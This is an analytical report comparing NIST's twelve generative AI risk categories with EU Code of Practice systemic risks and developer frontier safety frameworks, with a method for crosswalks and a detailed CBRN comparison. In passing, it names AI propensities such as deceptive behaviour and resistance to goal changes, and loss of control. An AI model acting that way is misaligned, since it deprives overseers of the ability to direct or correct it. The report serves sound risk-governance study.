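# NIST's twelve generative AI risk categories compared with EU and industry risk lists

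## The NIST profile and the three lists it is compared with

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into named categories. Several bodies have written one for artificial intelligence, and organisations use these lists to decide what to test for and guard against. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published a taxonomy for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio, video or other content. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) defines twelve risks that this technology creates or makes worse, ranging from help with building weapons to the energy used to train a model. This report calls it "the NIST profile" because the main title belongs to an older, more general document.

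Three other kinds of document cover some of the same risks as the NIST profile: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the International AI Safety Report, and the frontier safety frameworks that AI developers publish. People who work with more than one of them often build a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one list to those of another. A crosswalk can easily make the lists look interchangeable. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that tables matching clauses across NIST's general framework, the EU's AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 hide differences in legal status, in what each document governs and in what it treats as a risk. The same warning applies to the four lists compared here, which have different authors and very different consequences for the people who use them.

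### Who wrote each list, and what it is for

The NIST profile is a companion to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a general guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A "profile" applies that guide to a particular setting or technology. This one is voluntary and meant for organisations in any sector, including a hospital that buys a chatbot as well as the company that trained the model.

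The twelve categories serve mainly as an index. Dhiman counts more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile, and NIST tags each one with the risks it addresses. Action GV-1.3-003, for example, is to make a plan, before developing highly capable models, to test them periodically for misuse of weapons-related or offensive cyber capabilities. It is tagged with those two categories. An organisation worried about privacy can find the relevant actions by their privacy tag.

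Voluntary guidance can still gain some force when agencies and laws rely on it. US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the general framework as an expected baseline, according to Dhiman, and Colorado's original AI Act recognised it as a basis for a legal defence. Colorado repealed and replaced that statute in 2026, so this kind of recognition may not last.

Independent experts drafted the EU Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It is for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties have bound them since 2 August 2025 whether or not they sign. The Code's risk list is in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of the most capable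 models. The chapter sets out the "systemic risks" that signatories must assess, which EU law defines as large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

The International AI Safety Report has no legal force. About a hundred experts write it, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by governments that met at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The second full edition came out in February 2026. The report uses its categories to organise a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, and does not recommend how to respond.

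A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but a California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish one.

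When NIST adds a category, organisations get some more suggestions, but a developer that adds one to its own framework may have to delay a product. This difference probably explains a good part of why NIST's list is long and the developers' lists are short, aside from any disagreement about which harms matter.

### The twelve categories

NIST defines each category in a sentence or two, then discusses it at greater length. The table paraphrases the definitions. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "model weights" are the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

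| No. | NIST category | The definition in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to harmful information or design abilities relating to CBRN weapons or other dangerous materials |
| 2 | Confabulation | False output stated with confidence, which may mislead users; the popular word is "hallucination" |
| 3 | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Easier production of threatening or radicalising material and of advice to self-harm or break the law; difficulty limiting public exposure to hateful or stereotyping content |
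| 4 | Data Privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal and other sensitive data, including the re-identification of people in anonymised data |
| 5 | Environmental Impacts | Harm to ecosystems from the heavy computing needed to train and run models |
| 6 | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Stronger social biases, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs so uniform that they distort decisions |
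| 7 | Human-AI Configuration | Unhealthy relations between person and system: treating it as human, relying on it too much, shunning it, or growing emotionally entangled with it |
| 8 | Information Integrity | Easier production and spread of content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, leaves out uncertainty, or feeds large disinformation campaigns |
| 9 | Information Security | Lower barriers to cyberattacks, and more openings for attacks on AI systems, their training data, code and weights |
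| 10 | Intellectual Property | Easier unauthorised copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets, and plagiarism |
| 11 | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Easier production of abusive imagery, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| 12 | Value Chain and Component Integration | Third-party data, models or software of unclear origin or with poor vetting, which leaves downstream users with less transparency and accountability |

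The order is alphabetical, so the numbers say nothing about how serious or how likely a risk is.

NIST labels each risk in the middle column by its outcome, its object or its source, so some are risks "to" something and others are risks "of" or "from" something. The profile does not mark which kind of label each one is, but several are easy to sort. Environmental Impacts names an outcome. Data Privacy and Intellectual Property name objects, the things that can be harmed. Value Chain and Component Integration names a source, since bad components can lead to almost any kind of failure later. Confabulation is also a source, because it is a way that models behave.

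Categories built on different principles are bound to overlap. In one of NIST's examples, a model writes a false summary of a patient's records and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The false summary is Confabulation. If the doctor accepted it because they trusted the machine too much, the case also belongs under Human-AI Configuration, and NIST notes that such deference can make the risks of confabulation worse. If the hospital bought the model from a supplier it never vetted, Value Chain and Component Integration applies too. All three classifications are correct because each covers a different aspect of the same event.

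Smaller overlaps occur throughout the profile. Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which NIST discusses under Data Privacy when the passage is personal and under Intellectual Property when it is copyrighted. Stereotyping content appears in the third and sixth categories. NIST discusses "jailbreaking", which means wording a prompt to get around a model's restrictions, under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content and notes that it also relates to four other categories.

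Some NIST categories have the opposite problem of putting two unlike risks under one label. Information Security covers both the use of a model to attack other people's computers and attacks on the model itself, such as data poisoning, where an adversary tampers with the training data. These two risks have different victims and different remedies. Human-AI Configuration covers both people who trust a system too much and people who trust it too little.

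In a footnote, NIST suggests sorting the twelve categories into technical risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks, drawing partly on the interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report. The groups overlap, and Data Privacy appears in all three.

The labels are also inconsistent. The footnote refers to "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", a name that NIST dropped elsewhere in the final text, and one suggested action is tagged "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve categories. Searching for category names is therefore an unreliable way to match lists, even within the NIST document.

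### From executive order to final text

The profile originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST write a generative AI companion to the general framework. NIST drew on public comments and on its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open body that met online.

That group considered only governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from and how it has changed), testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST acknowledges that the suggested actions mainly address those four topics, so the number of actions under a category does not reliably indicate its importance. Information Integrity, for instance, has many tags from actions on watermarks and other provenance methods, and it would have fewer if the group had chosen another topic instead of provenance.

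NIST released a public draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The draft of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) already had twelve categories, and NIST asked commenters whether to sort them further. The final text came out on 26 July, and NIST withdrew the draft the same day. The count was still twelve, but the contents had shifted:

- "CBRN Information" became "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and its definition now took in design capabilities as well as information.
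- Hateful and stereotyping content moved out of a category named "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" and into the one on dangerous and violent material.
- The environmental category, at first about training alone, came to include the running of models.
- Human-AI Configuration lost about half its definition.

The last change matters most for a comparison with frontier lists. In the April draft, Human-AI Configuration included misaligned or badly specified goals, deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by AI systems, and abuse or unsafe repurposing by people. The final definition omits all of these. NIST's decision to cover only risks that already had empirical evidence may explain part of the cut, but hardly the removal of human misuse. The footnote with the three groups still places Human-AI Configuration under "misuse by humans", which fits the draft's definition much better than the final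 one and is probably left over from the draft.

NIST's catalogue lists the finished document under its eight authors, as Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Citations to Autio and to NIST AI 600-1 therefore refer to the same text.

### The profile's status in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the profile's legal basis, in January 2025. This had little practical effect, because NIST had already produced the document the order required, and following it was voluntary. Dhiman describes NIST's guidance as still widely adopted, and a 2026 version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still presents the profile as a tool for identifying the risks of generative AI.

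The parent framework has a firmer legal basis. NIST traces it to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which a president cannot revoke by order. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to certain subjects, including climate change. In August 2026, NIST said on its website that a revised version was in progress, but none appears to have come out by early December. The instruction, as NIST reports it, concerns the framework and does not mention the profile. Still, NIST organised the profile's suggested actions around the framework's subcategories, so a substantial change to the framework would presumably require a change to the profile. A crosswalk made now should record which version of each document it used.

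A change in federal terminology complicates searches for this material. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies are now supposed to write "super intelligence" or "SI". Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals. By the next day NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*, but the page's menu still read "AI Risk Management Framework". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in early December that some agencies were still writing "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but a federal document about the risks of super intelligence may only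 cover ordinary AI systems such as chatbots.

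## How to test whether two risk categories match

Since category names are unreliable, a crosswalk has to start from the definitions. It should also state how each pair of categories is related, which many crosswalks leave out. NIST's guide to building crosswalks for cybersecurity and privacy, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), gives the example of a table that links one standard's "Identity Governance" control to another's "Account Management". Readers can't tell from the table whether the two controls are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. Such a table points them to relevant passages, but they still have to read both documents to work out the relationship.

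The guide proposes three steps. The mapper first writes down the mapping's purpose and assumptions, then chooses which kinds of relationship the table will record, and finally judges each pair and documents the judgement. The purpose affects how close a match must be. A company that wants to reuse its EU test results as evidence for a NIST risk needs a much closer match than a researcher looking for related reading.

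Scarfone and colleagues were thinking mainly of controls and requirements. Risk categories need a little more preparation because they have more parts that can differ.

### Describing each category

Before comparing two categories, write down five things about each of them, using the definition and any discussion that comes with it:

- Harm: who or what ends up worse off, and how.
- Actor: who brings the harm about. This could be a criminal, a careless user, the developer, the AI system itself or nobody in particular.
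- Cause: what the model does, or fails to do, that leads to the harm.
- Severity: how bad the harm must be before it counts.
- Required evidence: what someone must show before the risk goes on the list, or before it triggers a duty.

Some of these will be blank for many categories and are best left that way. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences are, but most of its twelve definitions set no minimum for either. Filling in "severe" because the topic sounds severe changes the category.

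Two risk categories rarely match, however similar they sound, if one covers harm from a model's competence and the other covers harm from its incompetence. This distinction is one of the seven dimensions that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses to describe risks. For example, NIST's Confabulation is a failure of the model, whereas help with a weapon causes harm when the model succeeds. Making a model more capable may therefore reduce the first risk while increasing the second.

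Even careful people will describe the same category differently. Chin describes the reach of CBRN risk as "internalized", meaning the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved, but most victims of a chemical or biological attack would presumably be bystanders. It helps to have two people describe each category separately. Where they disagree, the definition is often vague, and the crosswalk should include a note about that.

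### The five verdicts

Each pair of categories then gets one of five verdicts. These correspond closely to the five relationships in *Relationship*, an entry in NIST's computer security glossary. They correspond less closely to the terms in SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies, which some AI risk taxonomies use.

| Verdict on category A, compared with B | When it applies | NIST's term | SKOS term |
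|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Every case that fits one fits the other | equal to | exactMatch |
| Broader | A takes in all of B's cases and some others | superset of | narrowMatch |
| Narrower | B takes in all of A's cases and some others | subset of | broadMatch |
| Partial overlap | They share cases, but each has some that the other lacks | intersects with | closeMatch or relatedMatch, roughly |
| No match | They share no cases | not related to | none |

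In SKOS, "A broadMatch B" means that B is the broader category. The SKOS terms look backwards because they describe the second category, and anyone who copies verdicts from a SKOS file without noticing this will reverse them.

The easiest way to compare categories A and B is to think of concrete cases. If a case fits A but not B, A can't be the "same" as B or "narrower". If another case fits B but not A, A can't be "broader" either. The verdict is then partial overlap if any case fits both, and no match if none does. The crosswalk should record the deciding cases so that others can dispute them.

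Without those cases, "partial overlap" means very little. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* matches the suggested actions in the NIST profile to a large catalogue of security controls. Its opening rows all have the verdict "intersects with", and the only reason listed is "Functional". The mapping may help a compliance team find relevant controls, but it doesn't show which part of an action a control doesn't cover.

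### Common errors

The most obvious error is matching by title, because categories with the same title can differ and categories with different titles can match. The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" to mean harm to society from wide use of AI, which is not what the term means in EU law. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared an OpenAI rule against giving tailored legal, medical or financial advice without professional review with a Google rule against the unlicensed practice of any profession. The rules share little wording, but both restrict a model's use for legal, medical and financial advice. Google's is broader because it also mentions accounting and government services.

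It is harder to spot when a comparison ignores severity. NIST's Information Security category includes help with phishing, even for a single scam email. A developer's cyber category may cover only attacks that could do enormous damage. Both categories are about hacking, but a company that has tested for the developer's category may know almost nothing about its exposure to everyday fraud.

Another error that spreadsheets encourage is forcing every category into a one-to-one match. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), which was built for auditing AI systems, avoids this. It maps its 70 active subcategories to 18 outside frameworks, including the NIST profile. One subcategory, for systems that produce worse outcomes for protected groups, has ten mappings across eight frameworks, including two different parts of the EU AI Act and two subdomains of the MIT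 AI Risk Repository, a large database of risks from published taxonomies.

None of those ten mappings is an exact match. Nine are "close", and the tenth records NIST's Harmful Bias or Homogenization as broader than the Eticas subcategory. This is partly because some of the frameworks list activities instead of harms. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to assess a system's impact, and that requirement can't exactly match a harm such as discrimination. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also complain that many taxonomies put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side, although the first is a way that harm arises, the second is the harm itself and the third is a more distant cause. Describing the harm and the cause separately prevents most of this confusion.

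### Measuring coverage

Once every pair has a verdict, it is tempting to sum up the crosswalk in a percentage. The usual measure is coverage:

Coverage of list A by list B = categories in A that have a match in B ÷ all categories in A

Swapping the lists usually changes the answer. Suppose a public library lists six AI risks and a developer lists three.

| Library's category | Developer's category | Verdict on the library's category |
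|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | None | No match |
| Leaks of personal data | None | No match |
| Copied text | None | No match |
| Hateful output | None | No match |
| Phishing emails | Cybercrime | Narrower |
| Faked pictures of local people | Deception of voters | Partial overlap |
| None | Biological weapons | No match |

If any verdict other than "no match" counts as a match, the developer's list covers two of the library's six categories, or 33%, and the library's list covers two of the developer's three, or 67%. The percentages differ because the same two matches make up a larger share of the developer's shorter list.

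The figures also depend on what counts as a match. A stricter rule would count a category as covered only if the other list contains all of it. Phishing falls entirely within cybercrime, so the developer's list still covers one of the library's six categories, or 17%. But the library's list covers none of the developer's categories, because phishing is only part of cybercrime and pictures of local people are only one way of deceiving voters. The same two lists have now produced four correct figures, ranging from 0% to 67%. A coverage figure should therefore always come with its direction and counting rule.

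None of the four is a measure of safety. If the library splits "leaks of personal data" into leaks of names, health details and borrowing records, it has eight categories, and the developer's coverage drops from 33% to 25% although no risk has changed. The calculation also gives copied text the same weight as biological weapons. An organisation could also have a complete list and do nothing about the risks on it.

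A risk can be mapped thoroughly across frameworks and still be poorly controlled. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link the leakage of personal information to seven outside frameworks and use published test results to grade an early version of GPT-4 on it. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. The crosswalk entry for this risk is about as thorough as such entries get, but it would be the same at any of these disclosure rates.

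Zeng and colleagues produced one of the largest sets of coverage figures. They read 24 documents line by line, without language models: eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and sixteen company policies from nine developers. They extracted 314 risk categories, which they grouped into 45, then 16, then 4. They then scored each company on how many of the 45 groups its policies covered, giving half a point for a group mentioned without elaboration. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI scored above 70%.

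Zeng and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a ranking of safety efforts. DeepSeek scored highest, but it was also the only company in the study that served users in the EU, the United States and China, so it had more rules to reflect. Some of the risks that Chinese rules require companies to guard against, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship, and covering them is hardly an improvement. The scores also depend on how detailed the categories are. A policy can apparently get full credit for a group by naming some of the detailed risks in it, so coverage of all 314 categories would probably be lower.

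AIR 2024's choice of documents limits its use in a comparison with the NIST profile. The company policies it covers are mostly rules about what customers may do with a model. Zeng and colleagues left out frontier safety frameworks because those guide a company's own decisions about releasing a model. A company's 70% score therefore doesn't show which dangerous capabilities the company tests for.

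The MIT AI Risk Repository is built from published taxonomies instead of policies. Its researchers extract each risk in a taxonomy and classify it by cause (whether a human or an AI brings it about, on purpose or not, before or after deployment) and by subject. The first edition, in 2024, had 777 risks from 43 taxonomies, sorted into 23 subdomains. The average taxonomy covered 34% of those subdomains, and the most comprehensive about 70%. By 2026 the repository had grown to more than 1,700 risks, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues report at least 74 existing taxonomies. Partial lists are therefore normal, and a gap in a developer's framework, or in NIST's list, is not by itself a sign of negligence.

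### CBRN: one title, several categories

CBRN risk is a good test of the procedure because it looks like the easiest match. NIST, the EU Code and several developers all use the label, and they use it for broadly the same harm, but the other parts of their descriptions differ.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, is the most convenient source for the developers' capability thresholds. It sets out those of six member companies side by side. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The developers' wording below is from May 2025, and they revise their frameworks often.

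| Source | Agents covered | Whose abilities matter | Information or uplift | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile | All four, plus "other dangerous materials or agents" | Malicious actors, particularly those without scientific training | Easier access to information or design capabilities | None in the definition |
| EU Code | All four | Malicious actors at any skill level; accidents also count | Significantly lower barriers, or significantly greater impact | Each company sets its own |
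| 2026 Safety Report | Biological and chemical | Novices and experts | Reviews evidence on both | None |
| Anthropic | All four | People with a basic science background; at a higher level, state programmes with moderate resources | Uplift over the online resources of 2023 | Two |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Novices with a basic technical background; at a higher level, experts, or the model working by itself | Uplift over the tools of 2021 | Two |
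| Google DeepMind | Defined by outcome: protocols that could help cause mass casualties | Actors with few resources | Significant assistance that substantially increases ability | One |

"Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had. It is a stricter standard than access to information. A chatbot that explains textbook material makes information easier to get, but it may not bring anyone closer to a weapon.

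The test cases point to partial overlap between NIST's category and the EU Code's, though the overlap is large enough that many people would call them the same. A model that makes dangerous information only slightly easier to find fits NIST's "eased access" but not the Code, which requires a significant fall in barriers. The Code also includes accidents, such as a serious release from a well-meaning laboratory that relied on a model's advice, whereas NIST's discussion is entirely about malicious actors. NIST's one-sentence definition mentions no actor, so someone using only that definition could reasonably argue that NIST's category is "broader" instead.

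NIST's category is broader than the 2026 Safety Report's section on these weapons, which covers only biological and chemical ones. A model that helped someone build a radiological device would fall under NIST's category but outside that section.

NIST's CBRN category is also broader than the developers', mainly because it includes less severe risks. It would cover everything that crosses Anthropic's lower threshold, plus a great deal of minor help that crosses no threshold. A model could reach OpenAI's higher threshold by using connected laboratory equipment to complete the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention. It is less clear that NIST's category covers this, because NIST defines it in terms of information and design capabilities, which don't obviously include laboratory work. But NIST also advises monitoring what data and tools a model can connect to, so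 it seems to have considered something similar. The crosswalk can defensibly call NIST's category "broader" if it notes this doubt.

Whether two categories match can also depend on the version of the profile. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) quotes the April 2024 draft definition, which ended with a catch-all that covered only "other dangerous biological materials". The final text dropped the restriction to biology, so a hazardous industrial chemical that nobody classes as a weapon could fit the current category, although it would not have fitted the draft.

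The developers' thresholds are harder to compare with each other than their similar wording suggests. The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on one core question, whether a model significantly enables people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. But every company qualifies the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the forum says deciding what this means is still a matter of judgement, so two companies could use identical words and act at quite different levels of uplift.

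OpenAI and Anthropic also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI's is 2021, before the first popular chatbots, so a model may show more uplift against it than against Anthropic's 2023 baseline. If a baseline moved forward every year, each new model might look only slightly better than the last, even as the total help available kept growing.

### How the evidence on CBRN has moved

The required evidence goes out of date faster than the rest of a description. In July 2024 NIST wrote that, according to recent research, language models gave someone planning a biological attack only "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries." It concluded that the models in those studies did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack.

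OpenAI ran one of the studies that NIST cited. It gave biological tasks to 100 people, half of them experts with doctorates and half students, and let some of them use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy scores on a ten-point scale by an average of 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND, a research organisation, had teams plan attacks in a role-playing exercise and found no significant difference between plans made with a language model and those made without one. These studies were reasonable grounds for what NIST wrote at the time, but they were small and tested models that are now very old.

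In 2025, developers began to apply stronger safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed a risk threshold. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its framework requires at the lower CBRN threshold, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model was over it. In July, OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The 2026 Safety Report describes several developers taking precautions because of this kind of uncertainty.

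NIST and the developers applied different evidence requirements, so the developers' conclusion does not refute NIST's. NIST limited its profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and then reported that the evidence for this one was weak. The developers asked whether they had enough evidence to dismiss the risk. An inconclusive study can support both positions, so a crosswalk that ignores the evidence requirement may show a conflict where the two mostly differ on whether evidence must establish a risk or rule it out.

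Larger trials in 2026 had more complicated results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on difficult computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, the novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet.

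The results for laboratory work were different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices, randomly assigned to work in a real laboratory with or without language models. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a virus. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with the internet alone. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The combined estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the range included both no benefit and a much larger one.

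Together, the trials suggest that by 2025 models were giving novices a lot of help with the knowledge involved, but that hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle. This fits NIST's remark that the effect of AI depends on what is holding malicious actors back. It also makes the difference between information and uplift much more important than it looked in 2024. The computer study is strong evidence of a risk if the risk is defined by access to information, as in NIST's definition. If the threshold is real help with producing a weapon, the evidence has to come from something closer to the laboratory trial, which was inconclusive. That trial also used models from mid-2025, so it may understate what a novice could do with those of December 2026.

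For these reasons, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers rely on several kinds of evaluation rather than a single score. NIST similarly notes that benchmarks often measure something narrower than the ability people claim they measure. This caution also applies to newer tests such as DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Scale AI published it in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISSI, a NIST centre that works on evaluating AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem could help show what a model knows about chemistry, but a high score would not by itself show that a novice could use that knowledge.

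On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" is the new federal term for AI. The draft is separate from the generative AI profile, so anyone who consults only the profile will still find the 2024 assessment that models provide minimal help.

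## Matching NIST's categories to the EU Code's systemic risks

CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory of the EU Code's safety and security chapter must assess. Most of NIST's other categories have no counterpart among those four, largely because a harm can be common, serious and well documented without meeting the legal definition of systemic risk. Nearly all of them appear elsewhere in the chapter.

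### The legal test

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, base the chapter's risk list on Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which defines "systemic risk". The definition has three conditions:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
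- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and users that depend on a model.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. On a literal reading, a danger that only the best models of 2025 posed could stop being systemic once much cheaper models posed it too, even though it would then threaten more people.

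NIST's inclusion rule is looser than the EU's. Generative AI has to create the risk or make it worse, and there has to be some evidence for it. Confabulation easily meets this rule, but under the EU definition, a provider could object that the risk is not specific to frontier models because small, old models also make things up.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter favour a narrow reading of the definition. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they call the first condition its core. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that it would bind only about 5 to 15 providers. The AI Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that mark within a few years. They recommended that the European Commission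 state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, but a crosswalk shouldn't treat this recommendation as settled law.

### What Appendix 1 contains

Appendix 1 of the chapter makes the definition easier for companies to apply. It starts with the five types of risk from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These are very broad, so the drafters added many examples. Some, such as privacy, the environment, non-discrimination, and violent, hateful or false content, resemble NIST categories. Others, including concentration of power and "non-human welfare", fall outside NIST's twelve.

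The appendix then turns to the nature of a systemic risk. Its three "essential" characteristics restate the legal conditions. Six "contributing" ones describe risks that deserve particular concern:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can strike faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks.
- The damage is hard or impossible to reverse.
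- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A risk presumably doesn't need all six. Slow and reversible harm can still be systemic if it meets the three essential conditions.

The Code then lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances" and other factors as sources of risk. A capability is something a model can do, such as find software vulnerabilities or plan over a long period. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as hallucinate or resist changes to its goals. Affordances come from the model's set-up and surroundings, such as its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

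The Code's separation of sources from risks affects the crosswalk because NIST lists both together. Hallucination is a risk category in NIST's list, but the Code classes it as a propensity, which is a source of risk. A provider must consider hallucination when identifying systemic risks under the Code, but needn't treat every hallucination as a systemic risk.

The appendix ends with the four specified systemic risks:

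- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents that involve these weapons or materials.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

### Two ways into an assessment

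CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess the four specified risks and must also identify any others that their own model poses. Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out the steps for identifying these other risks. The provider lists possible risks from the five broad types, drawing on the examples in the appendix. It takes into account what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

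If the provider identifies a systemic risk through this search, it has the same duties as for a specified risk. It must write scenarios of how the harm could occur, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable before putting the model on the market. The important difference is that the drafters already chose the four specified risks for assessment, while the provider decides which others to include.

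Suppose two providers, both acting in good faith, learn that some users have become emotionally dependent on companion apps built on their models. Public mental health is one of the appendix's examples, so both put the risk on their provisional lists. One provider might conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because people also grow attached to much weaker chatbots, and assess it no further. The other might find that its model's long memory and social skill create a kind of dependence that weaker models don't, and it would then have to run a full assessment.

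The evidence requirement is also different. NIST asks for existing evidence. Under the Code's recitals, which invoke the precautionary principle, signatories are expected to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, so a provider can't dismiss a risk just because nobody has measured it yet.

### The twelve categories compared

The table below compares NIST's final text of July 2024 with the Code's final text of July 2025. Each verdict compares the NIST category with the closest specified risk, so "broader" means the NIST category is broader. The last column shows where else the topic appears in Appendix 1, for providers doing their own search.

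Several rows depend on the assumption that a case counts as shared only if it fits both definitions directly, not because one problem could lead to the other. Without this rule, Confabulation would match CBRN, since a chatbot's false safety instructions could cause a chemical accident. NIST's source categories would likewise match almost everything.

| NIST category | Verdict against the four specified risks | Reason | Elsewhere in Appendix 1 |
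|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN Information or Capabilities | Partial overlap with CBRN | Only NIST includes minor help; only the Code includes accidents | CBRN capabilities, as a source |
| 2. Confabulation | No match | A false answer is not in itself any of the four | False content; hallucination, as a source |
| 3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Partial overlap with harmful manipulation | A mass radicalisation campaign fits both; self-harm advice to one person fits only NIST's | Illegal, violent, hateful and radicalising content |
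| 4. Data Privacy | No match | None of the four is about leaks or misuse of data | Privacy and personal data |
| 5. Environmental Impacts | No match | None of the four is about energy use or ecosystems | The environment |
| 6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization | No match | None of the four is about unequal treatment by a model | Non-discrimination; discriminatory bias, as a source; nothing on homogenization |
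| 7. Human-AI Configuration | No match | NIST's April 2024 draft would have overlapped with loss of control | Public mental health, which covers part of it |
| 8. Information Integrity | Partial overlap with harmful manipulation | An election disinformation campaign fits both; accidental errors fit only NIST's | False content; democratic processes |
| 9. Information Security | Broader than cyber offence | NIST's includes small attacks, and attacks on the model itself | Critical infrastructure; model theft, as a source |
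| 10. Intellectual Property | No match | None of the four is about copying | Not named, though "illegal content" might take in some cases |
| 11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | No match | None of the four is about sexual or degrading imagery | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, both by name |
| 12. Value Chain and Component Integration | No match | None of the four is about unvetted components | Not named as a risk; lack of transparency, as a source |

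The twelfth row can mislead anyone who searches by keyword, because "value chain" appears in both NIST's title and the EU's legal definition but means different things. The AI Act uses it for harm that spreads from a model to the businesses that depend on it, while NIST is concerned with bad components coming in from suppliers.

Coverage again depends heavily on direction and counting rule:

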